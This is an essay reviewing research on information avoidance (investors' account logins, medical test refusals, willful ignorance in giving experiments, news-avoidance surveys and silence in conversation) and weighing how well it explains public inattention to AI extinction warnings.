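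The second experiment randomly offered some people £2 instead of £1, which raised participation by about three-quarters as much as having a winning stock did. The third, with American investors, tested whether people wanted information. Some received a graph without figures and learned that they would see the exact prices and percentages if they took the second survey. This did not make them more likely to take it, though the estimate was imprecise. The graph had already shown whether the stock was up or down, so the experiment tested only the appeal of the figures.

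These experiments come close to testing whether people will turn down money to avoid a painful subject, but they also show that people mostly turn it down for other reasons. Of every 100 investors with a losing stock, 74 declined the survey, compared with 69 of every 100 with a winning one. The loss can therefore explain at most about 5 of the 74 refusals.

### When not looking helps

Investors may sometimes benefit from not checking their accounts. Small investors often sell after prices drop and then fail to buy again before prices recover, and those who don't look are less likely to panic and sell. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues quote the financial writer Rick Ferri, who left his fund statements unopened for about three years because his emotions had led him into bad decisions before.

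Sicherman and colleagues found that ostriches traded less in falling markets than other savers. Among clear ostriches whose trading also followed a clear pattern, 117 traded more after rises and 88 traded more after falls. Among clear anti-ostriches, 5 traded more after rises and 42 traded more after falls. But the records did not show what anyone bought or sold, and the researchers did not compare returns, so they could not say whether the ostriches ended up richer. They expected that not looking would help after short falls, which tend to reverse, and hurt in longer declines, which tend to continue.

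Avoiding their accounts also keeps investors from making sensible trades. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that when a recently bought stock had lost value, investors were less likely to buy or sell any of their other shares, and that the drop in logins accounted for almost all of the decline in trading. They quote James B. Stewart of the *New York Times*, who knew by his own rules that it was time to buy but would have had to see the value of his portfolio to do so.

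For people in debt, not looking is more clearly harmful. Olafsson and Pagel calculated that people could avoid substantial penalty charges by checking their bank accounts more often. In a separate paper, *The Ostrich in Us*, they found that people in Iceland checked less once their balance fell below zero, and less again as their overdraft grew. People checked more when they had just been paid and when they had more cash. They were not logging in simply to spend their wages, because the service could show them their accounts but could not make payments, as Olafsson and Pagel explain in an article for the World Economic Forum.

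### From share prices to AI warnings

The login studies show that many people look less when they expect to dislike what they see, even when looking is free and the information is about their own money. This probably happens sometimes with AI too. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about climate change and health warnings for the same reason, though they offer no data of their own on either. Their idea of attention utility may be the most useful part for AI, because someone who has already heard that AI might kill everyone learns little from the tenth article. She might skip it because she doesn't want to dwell on the subject, even if she isn't afraid of learning anything new.

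But investors are unusual in that the loss is their own and they often made the decision that led to it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues think wounded pride is part of why a losing stock is unpleasant to look at. Few readers of AI warnings, apart from people like Bengio, have a decision of their own to regret.

An investor can also act on her own, for example by selling her shares, moving her pension or spending less, whereas a reader can do very little about AI. This weakens the argument that ignorance prevents rash decisions, because most readers have no equivalent of selling in a panic.

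AI extinction risk has no precise measure like an account balance or a market index. To look for an ostrich effect, a researcher would have to decide which days brought worse news about extinction, and people who think the warnings are baseless would not agree that any did.

An effect of 9.5 percent is also too small to explain why so few of the people who tell pollsters that extinction is likely do anything about it. If alarming news about AI reduced reading by that much, about 90 out of every 100 people who would have read an article still would. The effect might be larger for AI, since extinction is worse than a bad day on the stock market, but savers checked their accounts more when the news about shares was at its worst.

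The 9.5 percent figure also measures only day-to-day changes in attention. It leaves out a saver who is so afraid to check her pension that she never logs in, and it would leave out someone who gave up reading about AI years ago. Most of the investors who avoided their accounts in these studies were waiting for the market to improve. An investor can check again the next day, and there is usually a better day to wait for.

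## Medical tests and experiments in which people decline to know

Unlike investors, people at risk of Huntington's disease can't expect better news if they wait. Huntington's is an incurable, inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and gradually takes away control of movement and thought. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, and a blood test can show whether they do years before symptoms appear.

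Only 7 percent of people at high risk of Huntington's disease take the test for it, although health insurance generally covers the cost, according to *Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2019). That figure comes from *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013), which also found that untested people were optimistic about their health and made big decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it decided differently.

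That difference suggests that the test result is useful even without a treatment because it changes what people do with their remaining years, though some people with a diagnosis may have changed their plans because they were already ill. Oster and colleagues explain both the optimism and the refusals with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of optimal expectations. The disease may also contribute to the optimism, since it can make people less aware of their own symptoms, as *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses. But it could not have this effect on the many people at risk who do not carry the gene.

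People were more likely to take the test if their risk was higher. A dislike of bad news can produce this pattern, although it seems to contradict the ostrich effect. Suppose someone feels −100p² about a danger with probability p, like the homeowner who declined the flood survey. A test that settles the question leaves her feeling −100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or −100p on average. The test therefore adds an average of 100p(1 − p) to her distress. That is 25 when p is 50 percent but only 9 when p is 90 percent, because she then has little hope left to lose. Below 50 percent, the pattern reverses under this formula, so each rise in risk makes the test more painful.

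An article about AI and extinction cannot give a definite answer the way a test for the Huntington's gene can, so a reader has less hope to lose by opening it. The article is also less useful for planning. A carrier of the gene can retire early or decide not to have children, but it is not obvious what someone should plan differently if AI might kill everyone.

### How many people avoid medical information

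James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that he would not learn about a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, asked how common such choices are. They pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that about 30 percent avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was higher for diseases that doctors can do less about:

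| Disease | What doctors can do | Share avoiding information | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Manage it | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | Often treat it | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | Treat but not cure it | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's | Little | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's | Little | 41% | 2–81% |

The order fits the idea that people avoid news they can do nothing about, but it is weak evidence for it. The intervals overlap, and the figure for Alzheimer's comes from only three studies. The studies also differed in whom they asked and how. Offer and colleagues expect beliefs about treatability to explain part of the variation, but they leave that question to future research. Yaniv and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their experiment, far more people wanted a test when a treatment existed.

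The 40 percent for Huntington's is also far below the 93 percent implied by Oster and colleagues' data. One likely reason is that the pooled figures include people who only said what they would probably do, and it is easier to say you would take a frightening test than to take it.

These figures also cover more than avoidance in the strict sense. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, a summary of the research, lists putting off doctor's appointments among the behaviours that counted. People also put off appointments for other reasons, such as losing a morning's pay. Link's *Health Information as "Fodder for Fears"*, an interview study of 31 people, found that ignoring health information and avoiding it were separate behaviours with different motives.

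Offer and colleagues also looked at whether people who felt more threatened by a disease avoided information about it more, and found a correlation of 0.00. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, so perceived threat seems to go with avoidance in some settings and with curiosity in others. This makes sense, because someone who thinks she is likely to be ill has more reason both to fear the result and to want it.

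Feeling helpless was a better predictor. People who were confident that they could manage their health avoided information less (a correlation of −0.28), and fatalists avoided it more (0.20). People who distrusted the medical system or felt overloaded with information also avoided it more. The strongest correlation was with perceived stigma (0.36), but only three studies measured it. None of these correlations is large. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in avoidance between people. Most of the studies were also observational, so avoidance might cause some of the helplessness.

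If AI is like disease in this respect, people who feel powerless will avoid the subject more than others do, but people who think extinction is likely will not. Many people may feel powerless, since there is no agreed remedy for the danger. Overload probably matters too, but it may lead to rational inattention rather than avoidance.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Asking people why they never collected a test result is one way to separate fear from inconvenience. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 percent never went back for the result, and 23 percent of this group, or about 4 in every 100 people tested, said they had been afraid to. Some of the others who never went back may have been afraid and not admitted it, even to themselves.

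Money gives a better answer, because an indifferent person would not turn down $10 to stay ignorant.

In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) used this method with 194 people, mostly college students. They offered tests for two incurable types of herpes virus: type 1, which usually causes cold sores, and type 2, which usually affects the genitals. Participants first saw graphic pictures of the symptoms, which left little doubt about which type was worse, according to KPBS (2014). Everyone had blood drawn, so no one could avoid the needle by refusing a test.

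Only 6.7 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid the type 1 test, and 11.9 percent did so to avoid the type 2 test. More people gave up $10 to get their results, about 23 percent for type 1 and 25 percent for type 2. The rest, more than 60 percent in each case, would not give up $10 either to avoid the test or to get the result.

The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports that participants were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type of herpes. This ratio comes from the half of the sample who made their herpes choices before a separate lottery experiment. Among all 194 participants, 23 avoided the test for the more feared type and 13 avoided the test for the other, a ratio of less than two to one. The difference is in the direction one would expect if dread drives avoidance, but the numbers are small.

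The avoiders' later answers make their motives less clear. Of 25 people who had given up money to avoid a test, 15 said afterwards they would like to know whether they had herpes. They may have wanted to find out in private or at a better time, misunderstood the original choice, or said what they thought they should say. Nine of the ten who did not want to know said a positive result would cause them needless stress, but five also worried that other people would find out.

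The lottery experiment shows that people may also pay to put off news they have little reason to fear. Participants could learn immediately or later whether they had won a prize. When the prize was $10, 36 percent gave up 50 cents to wait. Hardly anyone would dread not winning $10, so perhaps those who paid enjoyed the suspense. When the prize was $100, only 25 percent paid to wait, and 43 percent paid to find out early.

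Ganguly and Tasoff also asked people about two invented diseases. Participants feared one more than the other, rating it 6.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale, but they avoided the two tests at almost the same rate (15 and 16 percent). This fits Offer and colleagues' finding that perceived threat does not predict avoidance, and it makes the herpes result look less like a general rule, although no participant had to face a real test result.

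An experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao, which Golman and colleagues describe, matches the ostrich effect better. Participants took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks, then received a hint about their results. Those who got a discouraging hint were less likely to want their full results, and some paid not to see them.

If people treated AI warnings like the type 2 herpes test, about one in eight would give up $10 to avoid reading one, and twice as many would give up $10 to read one. The comparison is rough because a herpes result is private, definite and about one's own body, while an article about AI describes a danger that everyone shares and many readers will doubt.

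### Small payments in Malawi

Small payments can also show how strongly people want to avoid something. Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, studied people in rural Malawi who had already taken an HIV test and had to visit a centre to learn the result. She randomly varied how much they would receive for going and how far away the centre was. Without payment, 34 percent went, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. According to *HIV prevention cost-effectiveness*, a review of prevention programmes, as little as a tenth of a day's wage had a large effect.

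Without payment, 66 of every 100 people did not learn their result, but a very small sum would have persuaded about half of them to do so. That half either did not fear the answer or feared it only weakly, so the number who stayed away does not show how many people were terrified. Money may also have given people an excuse to be seen at the centre. Thornton's payments cannot separate mild dread from reluctance to make the trip, because a small payment can overcome either. Some of the people who still stayed away may have been determined to avoid their result, but others may have been ill, busy or too far from the centre.

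Learning the result did not always lead to much action. Two months later, people with HIV who had learned their status were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who had not, but they bought only about two on average. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that most people's long-term behaviour changed little.

Many people do little even when they learn something important about their own health and can act on it. This weakens the case for avoidance as an explanation of public inaction on AI. Someone who reads everything about AI risk has fewer useful things to do than a person with HIV, so getting more people to read the warnings might not produce much more action.

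### Ignorance about harm to others

People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In the usual experiment, a player chooses between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. Option A might pay her $6 and option B $5, but she does not know what the stranger would get. Option A is equally likely to be better for them both or to leave the stranger with almost nothing. She can find out for free by clicking a button.

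*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that about 40 percent of people chose not to learn how their decisions would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when everyone was given the information. Vu and colleagues concluded that people stayed ignorant mainly out of selfishness. A player who doesn't know that she is hurting someone can choose the option that pays her more and still think well of herself.

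tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, argue that this conclusion is premature. A player who has not clicked has no reason to choose $5 over $6, so she will take the $6 whether she was dodging an unpleasant truth or simply not paying attention. Her selfish choice therefore says little about why she did not click.

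They tested this by changing whose money was at stake. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 percent stayed ignorant. When they divided it between two charities and had to weigh a larger total against a fairer split, 20.4 percent stayed ignorant, although they had nothing to gain. In a third version, 13.5 percent did not click even though clicking would only have shown which option gave a charity more, with no downside for anyone.

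Selfishness still seems to matter for some people. When participants' own money was at stake, 41 percent of the decisions to stay ignorant came from people who clicked in both of the other versions. But 33 percent came from people who never clicked and were probably not paying much attention, and 19 percent came from people who skipped the information whenever it might have forced a hard choice.

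Guilt would make someone avoid AI warnings only if she suspected that reading them would oblige her to act. An engineer at an AI company might fear having to resign, and a keen user of its products having to give them up. Most people would learn of no such duty, because there is no agreed remedy for them to support. They might still dislike having to weigh the medicines that AI could help discover against a disputed chance of extinction. The 13.5 percent who would not click a button to help a charity are also a reason not to read too much into a skipped article.

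### Whether the same people avoid everything

If avoidance were a general trait, researchers could identify the people most likely to avoid AI warnings without mentioning AI. Ho and colleagues tried to measure such a trait with a 13-item questionnaire. Most of the items describe a situation and ask whether the respondent would want to know something, such as their life expectancy or how attractive other people find them. In the first study, which had 380 participants, 32 percent of answers were that the respondent would "probably" or "definitely" not want to know. When another group of 500 people answered twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.64, so people's attitudes to information are fairly stable, at least for a month.

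The answers fell into three groups by subject (health, money and personal qualities), but all three also reflected a general tendency to want or avoid information. Someone who does not want to know about her health is somewhat more likely to feel the same about her finances, but her preference about one is not enough to reliably predict her preference about the other.

In a third study, 1,430 people answered the questionnaire and, two weeks before or after, had a chance to visit a website with information they might not like. One site showed how climate change would affect the weather and wildlife where they lived. The questionnaire did not mention climate, but each extra point on its four-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing to visit that site by 1.69 (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 2.94). Most people's scores were close together, so the practical difference was smaller than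 that figure suggests. If an average person had an even chance of visiting the site, someone keener on information than about five-sixths of the others would have had a 56 percent chance.

The scale also predicted whether people wanted to know about the gender pay gap in their occupation and about facts awkward for their political party. Its questions about money predicted interest in the pay gap but not who would look at a retirement calculator, even though money was one of the areas the scale was designed for.

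Climate change is the closest of these subjects to AI, because it is also a public danger. A general dislike of information would probably also have some effect on who reads AI warnings, but not enough to explain why most people do not engage with them. Researchers should also be careful about measuring this dislike with direct questions. In Ho and colleagues' study, an older questionnaire with abstract statements like "I would rather not know" did not predict what people chose to look at.

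### What makes people more willing to know

Cheering people up does not seem to make them less likely to avoid a test. Before offering the herpes tests, Ganguly and Tasoff showed half of their participants a comedy routine by Robin Williams and the other half peaceful scenes of Alaska. The comedy group had about 1.1 times the odds of paying to avoid the type 2 test, but the true effect could plausibly range from halving the odds to more than doubling them. The comedy also barely improved people's moods. Among all participants, those who felt better were, if anything, more likely to pay to avoid the type 2 test, perhaps because they wanted to protect their good mood.

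Making people feel more capable looks more promising. In Offer and colleagues' data, people who were more confident in managing their health tended to avoid information less, and in Ho and colleagues' second study, general self-confidence correlated at 0.21 with wanting information. These correlations do not show that making someone more confident would change what she wants to know. It is also unclear how a campaigner could honestly make people confident about AI, since the experts who give the warnings disagree about whether anything will work.

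Campaigners might also avoid blaming their audience. Vu suggests that moralising threatens people's good opinion of themselves and so encourages wilful ignorance, although she says researchers still need to test this systematically. She recommends praising good deeds and making the ethical option the default. This advice best fits AI campaigns that might make people feel accused, for example by telling chatbot users that they are helping to bring about extinction.

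J-PAL reports that rapid testing at home, which removed the need for a trip, increased take-up in Malawi more than anything else the programme tried. *The worse the better?*, a study of cash payments and mental health, reports that about 92 percent of 3,251 people accepted a free HIV test when interviewers offered one in a 2006 survey there. People who would not have looked for the information often accepted it when someone brought it to them. A report on the evening news can bring people a warning about AI in the same way, provided they still watch the news.

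## Avoiding news about wars, climate and other public threats

Oxford University's Reuters Institute surveyed 97,055 people in 48 countries and territories for its *Digital News Report 2025*. Forty percent said they sometimes or often found themselves "actively trying to avoid news these days", which is known as selective news avoidance. The figure was 29 percent in 2017 and, according to MyJoyOnline, 39 percent in 2024.

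Rates of news avoidance range from 63 percent in Bulgaria to 11 percent in Japan. Trust may explain part of this difference. In Greece, where 22 percent of people trust the news, 60 percent avoid it. Finland has one of the highest levels of trust, at 67 percent, and the Nordic countries have some of the lowest rates of avoidance. People who think reporters mislead them have a reason to skip the news even if it doesn't upset them. Likewise, someone who regards AI extinction warnings as industry hype might skip a report about them out of distrust.

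### The reasons people give

About 71 percent of the people surveyed avoided the news at least occasionally. The researchers asked them why, and they could choose more than one reason:

| Reason | Share of those who avoid news | Approximate share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| It has a bad effect on my mood | 39% | 28% |
| The amount of news wears me out | 31% | 22% |
| There is too much coverage of war and conflict | 30% | 21% |
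| There is too much coverage of politics | 29% | 20% |
| There is nothing I can do with the information | 20% | 14% |
| It leads to arguments I would rather avoid | 18% | 13% |
| It doesn't feel relevant to my life | 18% | 13% |
| It is too hard to understand | 9% | 6% |

The answer about mood is the closest to information avoidance, and the answer about relevance is closer to rational inattention. Most of the other answers could reflect either. For example, both indifferent and frightened people have little reason to follow news they can do nothing about. A 45-year-old British woman quoted in Press Gazette's *News avoidance at record levels* complained that world news was too depressing and that most channels were reporting the same things. She had reason both to protect her feelings and to save time.

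The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) distinguishes consistent avoiders, who typically have little interest in news and little education, from selective avoiders, who feel overloaded and avoid news at certain times or on certain topics to protect themselves. Consistent avoiders would miss most reports about AI along with other news, so fear of AI isn't needed to explain why they miss them. Only the selective avoiders resemble the people who supposedly turn away from AI warnings out of fear.

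If 28 percent of people avoid some news to protect their mood, the share who avoid AI extinction warnings for that reason is probably smaller, since many of them were presumably thinking of other subjects when they answered. But 28 percent is not a firm upper limit. Some people may not realize they are protecting their feelings, and someone who reads the news every morning might skip every article about AI without considering herself a news avoider.

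### Trying to avoid the news and succeeding

People who say they "sometimes" avoid the news could include a man who turns off the radio during one bad week and a woman who has hardly watched a bulletin in years. The headline figure also depends on which answers researchers count. Bock (2025), in *Survey*, reports that 71 percent of German internet users avoid the news "at least sometimes". That figure must include people who avoid the news only occasionally, because no country in the report exceeds 63 percent without them, so it does not show that avoidance is more common in Germany than in Bulgaria.

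People who try to avoid the news may still see plenty of it. The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 2,101 Americans aged 13 and over. Fifty-four percent said they often or sometimes tried to avoid news in general, yet 79 percent named at least one kind of news they followed regularly, so at least 33 percent did both.

The overlap is almost as large on social media. Sixty-eight percent said they often or sometimes tried to avoid news there, and 60 percent got news there at least once a week, so at least 28 percent must have done both. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Many Democrats are stressed out by the news* (2026) includes a similar comment that people who want to avoid news about President Trump probably can't, because most national political news involves him.

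These surveys are weaker evidence of behaviour than investors' login records because they rely on how people remember and describe their own habits. People who dislike the news may overstate how much they avoid it, and people who think good citizens keep up with events may understate their avoidance.

### What people avoid most

In the Media Insight Project's survey, 71 percent of Americans said they often or sometimes tried to avoid news about celebrities, more than for any other topic. The figure was 62 percent for news about Trump, 57 percent for national politics and 53 percent for local politics. Teenagers, who follow entertainment news more than adults do, were less likely to avoid celebrity news (56 percent against 72 percent). Few people avoid celebrity news out of dread. When people say that they are "actively trying to avoid" a subject, they often seem to mean that it bores or annoys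 them.

News about Trump provides a better test of whether distress matters, because one can compare people who are likely to find it upsetting with people who are not. The American Press Institute, a partner in the survey, reports that 68 percent of Democrats avoided news about him, compared with 50 percent of Republicans. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Democrats were also more likely to follow national politics regularly and to find the news too stressful. Indifference therefore doesn't easily explain why more Democrats avoided news about Trump.

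But half of Republicans also avoided news about Trump. If the same share of Democrats would have avoided it without any special dislike of him, that dislike accounts for only 18 percentage points of the Democrats' 68%. This estimate is rough because Republicans may have had unpleasant feelings of their own, for example about coverage they considered unfair. It also compares whole parties, so it does not show that the most upset Democrats were the ones who avoided the news.

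Distress also includes feelings other than fear. Fernando Ocegueda, a Democrat in Los Angeles, said he had cut back on political news because he disagreed with Trump's decisions. He may have been angry rather than afraid. Someone might likewise avoid AI news because she is tired of hearing technology executives talk, even if extinction doesn't worry her.

### Long wars

People who avoid news about a threat should be more worried about it than other people are if fear drives them away, and less worried if they lack interest.

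War is the public threat people mention most often when explaining why they avoid the news. Across all countries, 30 percent of avoiders complained of too much war coverage, compared with 39 percent in Germany and 38 percent in Portugal, where the war in Ukraine was one of the main subjects people were tired of. Portuguese researchers quoted in Portugal Resident's *Trend of avoiding news alive and well in Portugal* attribute the stronger fatigue in Europe to the continent's closeness to the fighting.

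This explanation does not fit Portugal itself very well. The country is about as far from Ukraine as one can get in continental Europe, yet its war fatigue is above the European average. Finland and Norway, which border Russia, belong to the region where people avoid the news least. Taiwan, which China threatens to take by force, has an avoidance rate of only 21 percent. These low rates cover news of every kind, and high trust may explain some of them, so fear of war could still be a motive. But they suggest that living near a threat doesn't by itself make people stop following the news.

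"Too much coverage" could also mean that news of a war has become repetitive. In the first week, each bulletin may contain something new and important. Three years later, many bulletins report another few kilometres of front line, and a person who watches less may be missing little. The Reuters Institute thought that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East might have contributed to the high avoidance of 2024, but either distress or boredom could explain such an effect.

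These figures don't show whether the people tired of war news were more afraid of war than everyone else. The reasons given in Portugal suggest that this may differ between groups. Women and older people more often mentioned fatigue and the emotional effect of the news, while younger people more often found it irrelevant or hard to follow, or felt powerless. If some people avoid a subject because it upsets them and others because it means little to them, worry and avoidance could be almost uncorrelated across the whole population. Such a mixture could be one reason Offer and colleagues found zero correlation between perceived threat and avoidance of medical information.

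### The pandemic and climate change

The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that people can value frightening news when it is useful. Trust in the news had been falling for years in Britain and Germany, but it rose briefly when the pandemic began. The Reuters Institute attributes this to news becoming more valuable to many people. People could use the news to decide whether to travel, visit a grandparent or go to work. AI extinction warnings rarely help anyone make such everyday decisions.

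However, a person can trust the news and still turn it off, and the rise in trust does not show whether people who avoided news about the virus were more worried than others or took fewer precautions. Those two questions matter for AI because people who avoid news about a threat might still act on it. Someone who stops watching reports about a virus because they frighten her might still wash her hands, or she might forget about the virus.

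Climate change is a closer comparison with AI than a pandemic is. The Reuters Institute found that younger people were more likely than older people to say they felt powerless about problems such as climate change and economic insecurity. People who give this as a reason for avoiding the news presumably think the problems are serious, so they are unlikely to be indifferent. This is some evidence that worried people avoid climate news, but the survey did not compare avoiders' level of worry with other people's.

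Low readership of climate news would not be good evidence of fear either. Only 28 percent of Americans in the Media Insight Project's survey said they regularly followed news about the environment. The figures for sport and schools were about the same (27 percent each), and people do not generally find those subjects frightening. The survey did not ask whether anyone tried to avoid environmental news, so its results do not show how many people turned away from the subject and how many just read about something else.

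### Why bad news attracts clicks

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) found in *Negativity drives online news consumption* that more negative headlines attracted more readers, the opposite of what we would expect if bad news drove people away. They analysed 22,743 randomised trials, with about 105,000 versions of stories, from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story to see which one attracted the most clicks. Because the story stayed the same, differences in clicks came from the way Upworthy presented it.

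Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it. The effect is small. Readers clicked about 5.7 million times on stories that appeared 370 million times, or roughly 154 clicks for every 10,000 appearances, and one more negative word would add three or four clicks.

Even so, the result counts against a simple version of the avoidance hypothesis. If people mainly skipped articles because they expected them to be upsetting, more people should have read on when the headline was less alarming, but in these trials slightly fewer did. People are often curious about bad news, as Golman and colleagues would expect.

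The trials are limited evidence about AI. They ran from 2012 to 2015, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and involved the readers of one website that was trying hard to win clicks. People who had already stopped following the news were less likely to be among those readers. Negative words also don't always refer to threats. "Terrible" would count as negative in a headline about a restaurant as well as in one about a war, and readers may enjoy the restaurant story.

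People can be drawn to individual bad stories and still withdraw when there are too many of them. Suppose a news site makes its headlines more alarming, and a daily reader opens 10 percent more articles per visit. The articles leave her gloomy, so she starts skipping one day a week. She now reads about 6 percent fewer articles, because the extra ones she opens do not make up for the missed day. A headline test would record her extra clicks but not the skipped day.

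A survey might then record her as a news avoider, and both results would be correct, because clicks measure which story people open and the survey measures whether they look at the news at all. The clickers and the avoiders may also be different people, since a site can gain clicks from readers who like alarming stories while other readers leave.

Doomscrolling, the habit of reading one bad story after another online despite feeling worse for it, combines the two tendencies in one person. A doomscroller may sincerely say she is trying to avoid the news, because she wishes she could stop. Some of the Americans who get news on social media every week while trying to avoid it there may be in this position. Others may just scroll past it, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two groups.

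Cutting back on news may be a way of managing a strong interest in it. The American Press Institute reports that about a third of people who pay for or donate to media said that trying to create boundaries around their time on their phones and online described them well, compared with 21 percent of people who do not pay. A person who takes a break after months of reading about AI risk is avoiding the subject, but she already knows the warnings and may be acting on them.

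### No survey of AI news avoidance

No published survey appears to include a question about whether people avoid news about AI, or specifically about AI extinction warnings. The Media Insight Project asked Americans whether they got news from chatbots and how much they blamed AI companies for misinformation, but it did not list AI among the subjects they could say they followed or avoided. The Reuters Institute asked how comfortable people were with AI-written news. Both surveys covered AI as a way of producing or delivering news.

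A survey could fill the gap by asking, "How often do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news stories about AI?" The answer would mean little by itself, because even if 60 percent said often or sometimes, fewer people would be avoiding AI news than celebrity news. The survey would also need to ask whether respondents had come across such stories, how likely they thought extinction was and how reading about it made them feel. Fear would be a plausible explanation if the most worried respondents avoided the stories most, particularly if they avoided other subjects less.

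Publishers could also study what readers do. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* has an app, Kompakt, with a button that filters out difficult stories when readers are tired of the news. Records of when people press such a button, and what they had just read, would resemble the investors' login records much more closely than any survey does. If readers pressed it more often after reports of worsening AI risks than after equally long reports on a dull subject, that would be evidence of an ostrich effect.

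## Changing the subject: silence in conversation

Someone who skips the news can still hear about a danger from a friend, unless the friend avoids the subject too. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, the sociologist Kari Norgaard describes a rural community in western Norway, which she gives the pseudonym Bygdaby, where people knew and worried about climate change but kept it out of their daily lives. Hulme (2026), in *Hulmes 2011 Book of the Year*, reports that the community had about 12,000 residents and that Norgaard spent ten months there in 2000 and 2001.

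### Knowing and not talking in Bygdaby

People in Bygdaby often mentioned global warming, but they did not dwell on it or wonder aloud whether their grandchildren would ski on real snow. Kjersti, a teacher in her thirties, said, "We live in one way, and we think in another." A woman called Vigdis said the subject frightened her when she sat down and thought about it, but that it did not enter her everyday life.

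Norgaard explains this partly by unwritten rules about conversation and emotion. Residents found climate change confusing and could not talk about it easily, so it did not suit small talk. People were supposed to be tough and in control, but the subject made them feel afraid and helpless. It also made them feel guilty, since they drove, flew south on holiday and lived in a country that sold oil while priding itself on its environmental record. They coped by limiting how much they heard, not thinking too far ahead and concentrating on things they could do something about. Some said that Norway was a small country anyway, or at least not as bad as America.

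Rules like these can silence people who feel no dread themselves. A newcomer who was curious about climate change would soon notice that the subject made conversations awkward and stop raising it.

Norgaard's interviews show how residents explained their own behaviour, but a study of one community cannot establish whether fear or the rules mattered more. Some residents may also have been less worried than they sounded when a sociologist asked. The share of Norwegians who told pollsters they were very worried about global warming fell from 40 percent in 1989 to under 10 percent in 2001. Norwegian sociologist Ottar Hellevik thought people could not live with so much pessimism for long. That would be a form of avoidance, but their opinions may simply have changed.

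### Open secrets

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Zerubavel (2006) gives a more general account of why groups avoid subjects that all their members know about. He calls this a conspiracy of silence, though the members need not plan it. He attributes it mainly to fear and embarrassment.

This kind of silence takes cooperation, because one person has to avoid telling and the other has to avoid asking. Zerubavel mentions a woman whose mother had survived the Holocaust and never told her how her grandmother was killed. The daughter could not say whether she or her mother had stopped the conversation.

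Zerubavel argues that an open secret, unlike an ordinary one, gets easier to keep as more people know it. If two people avoid a subject, either can end the silence by persuading the other to talk. In a larger group, each member sees several people ignoring the subject and watching one another ignore it. She may begin to doubt her own judgement, and if she speaks up she breaks a rule that the whole group seems to accept. Speaking up also gets harder with time, since anyone who finally raises the subject may have to explain why she said nothing before. People also tend not to discuss their avoidance. When Zerubavel presented these ideas to about a dozen colleagues, only two mentioned the talk to him afterwards.

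He expects people to be more open with close friends and equals than with superiors or in public. A person who speaks up usually needs somebody else to back her. At a Columbia University memorial for Martin Luther King in 1968, the student leader Mark Rudd took the microphone and accused the university's leaders of hypocrisy. Forty people followed him out, and the vice president then gave his eulogy as if nothing had happened. Zerubavel (2007) says in *Don't Rock the Boat* that groups often denounce the person who speaks up as a traitor.

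Zerubavel draws his examples from memoirs, films, novels and the news. He chose them because they illustrate silence, so they cannot show how often large groups talk freely about an unpleasant subject.

AI extinction warnings do not fit the idea of a nationwide open secret well, because newspapers print them, pollsters ask about them, and many people who have heard them do not believe them. The idea fits smaller groups better. Six friends at dinner might each have read an alarming article that week and be waiting for someone else to mention it.

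Zerubavel's favourite example, the story of the emperor's new clothes, also suggests an explanation for silence that does not require dread. None of the courtiers can see the cloth, but each thinks the others can and praises it to avoid looking stupid.

### Misjudging what other people think

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations in which most people hold a view but think that most others do not. In an Australian study, more than half of the respondents thought that humans were causing climate change, but on average they guessed that only 40 percent of the public agreed. Barely 5 percent denied that the climate was changing, but those who did thought that more than 40 percent of the public shared their view.

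Silence can keep such mistakes going. Someone who never hears her friends mention climate change may conclude that they don't care about it and say nothing herself. Her silence may then mislead them in the same way. The psychologist Sandra Geiger describes this spiral in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*. According to the University of Oregon, Norgaard has made a similar point, so her account doesn't rely only on dread.

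Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, tested whether beliefs about other people's opinions affect who speaks up. (This is Nathaniel Geiger, not Sandra.) They first asked students at Pennsylvania State University to pick the graph that best showed what other students thought about climate change. Six weeks later, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined sitting in the library with four classmates when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, and how competent they would seem if they did, on scales from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely):

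| What the student thought of other students | Likelihood of discussing climate change | Likelihood of seeming competent |
|---|---|---|
| Most are concerned | −0.23 | 0.81 |
| Most are disengaged | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| They are polarised | −0.44 | 0.69 |
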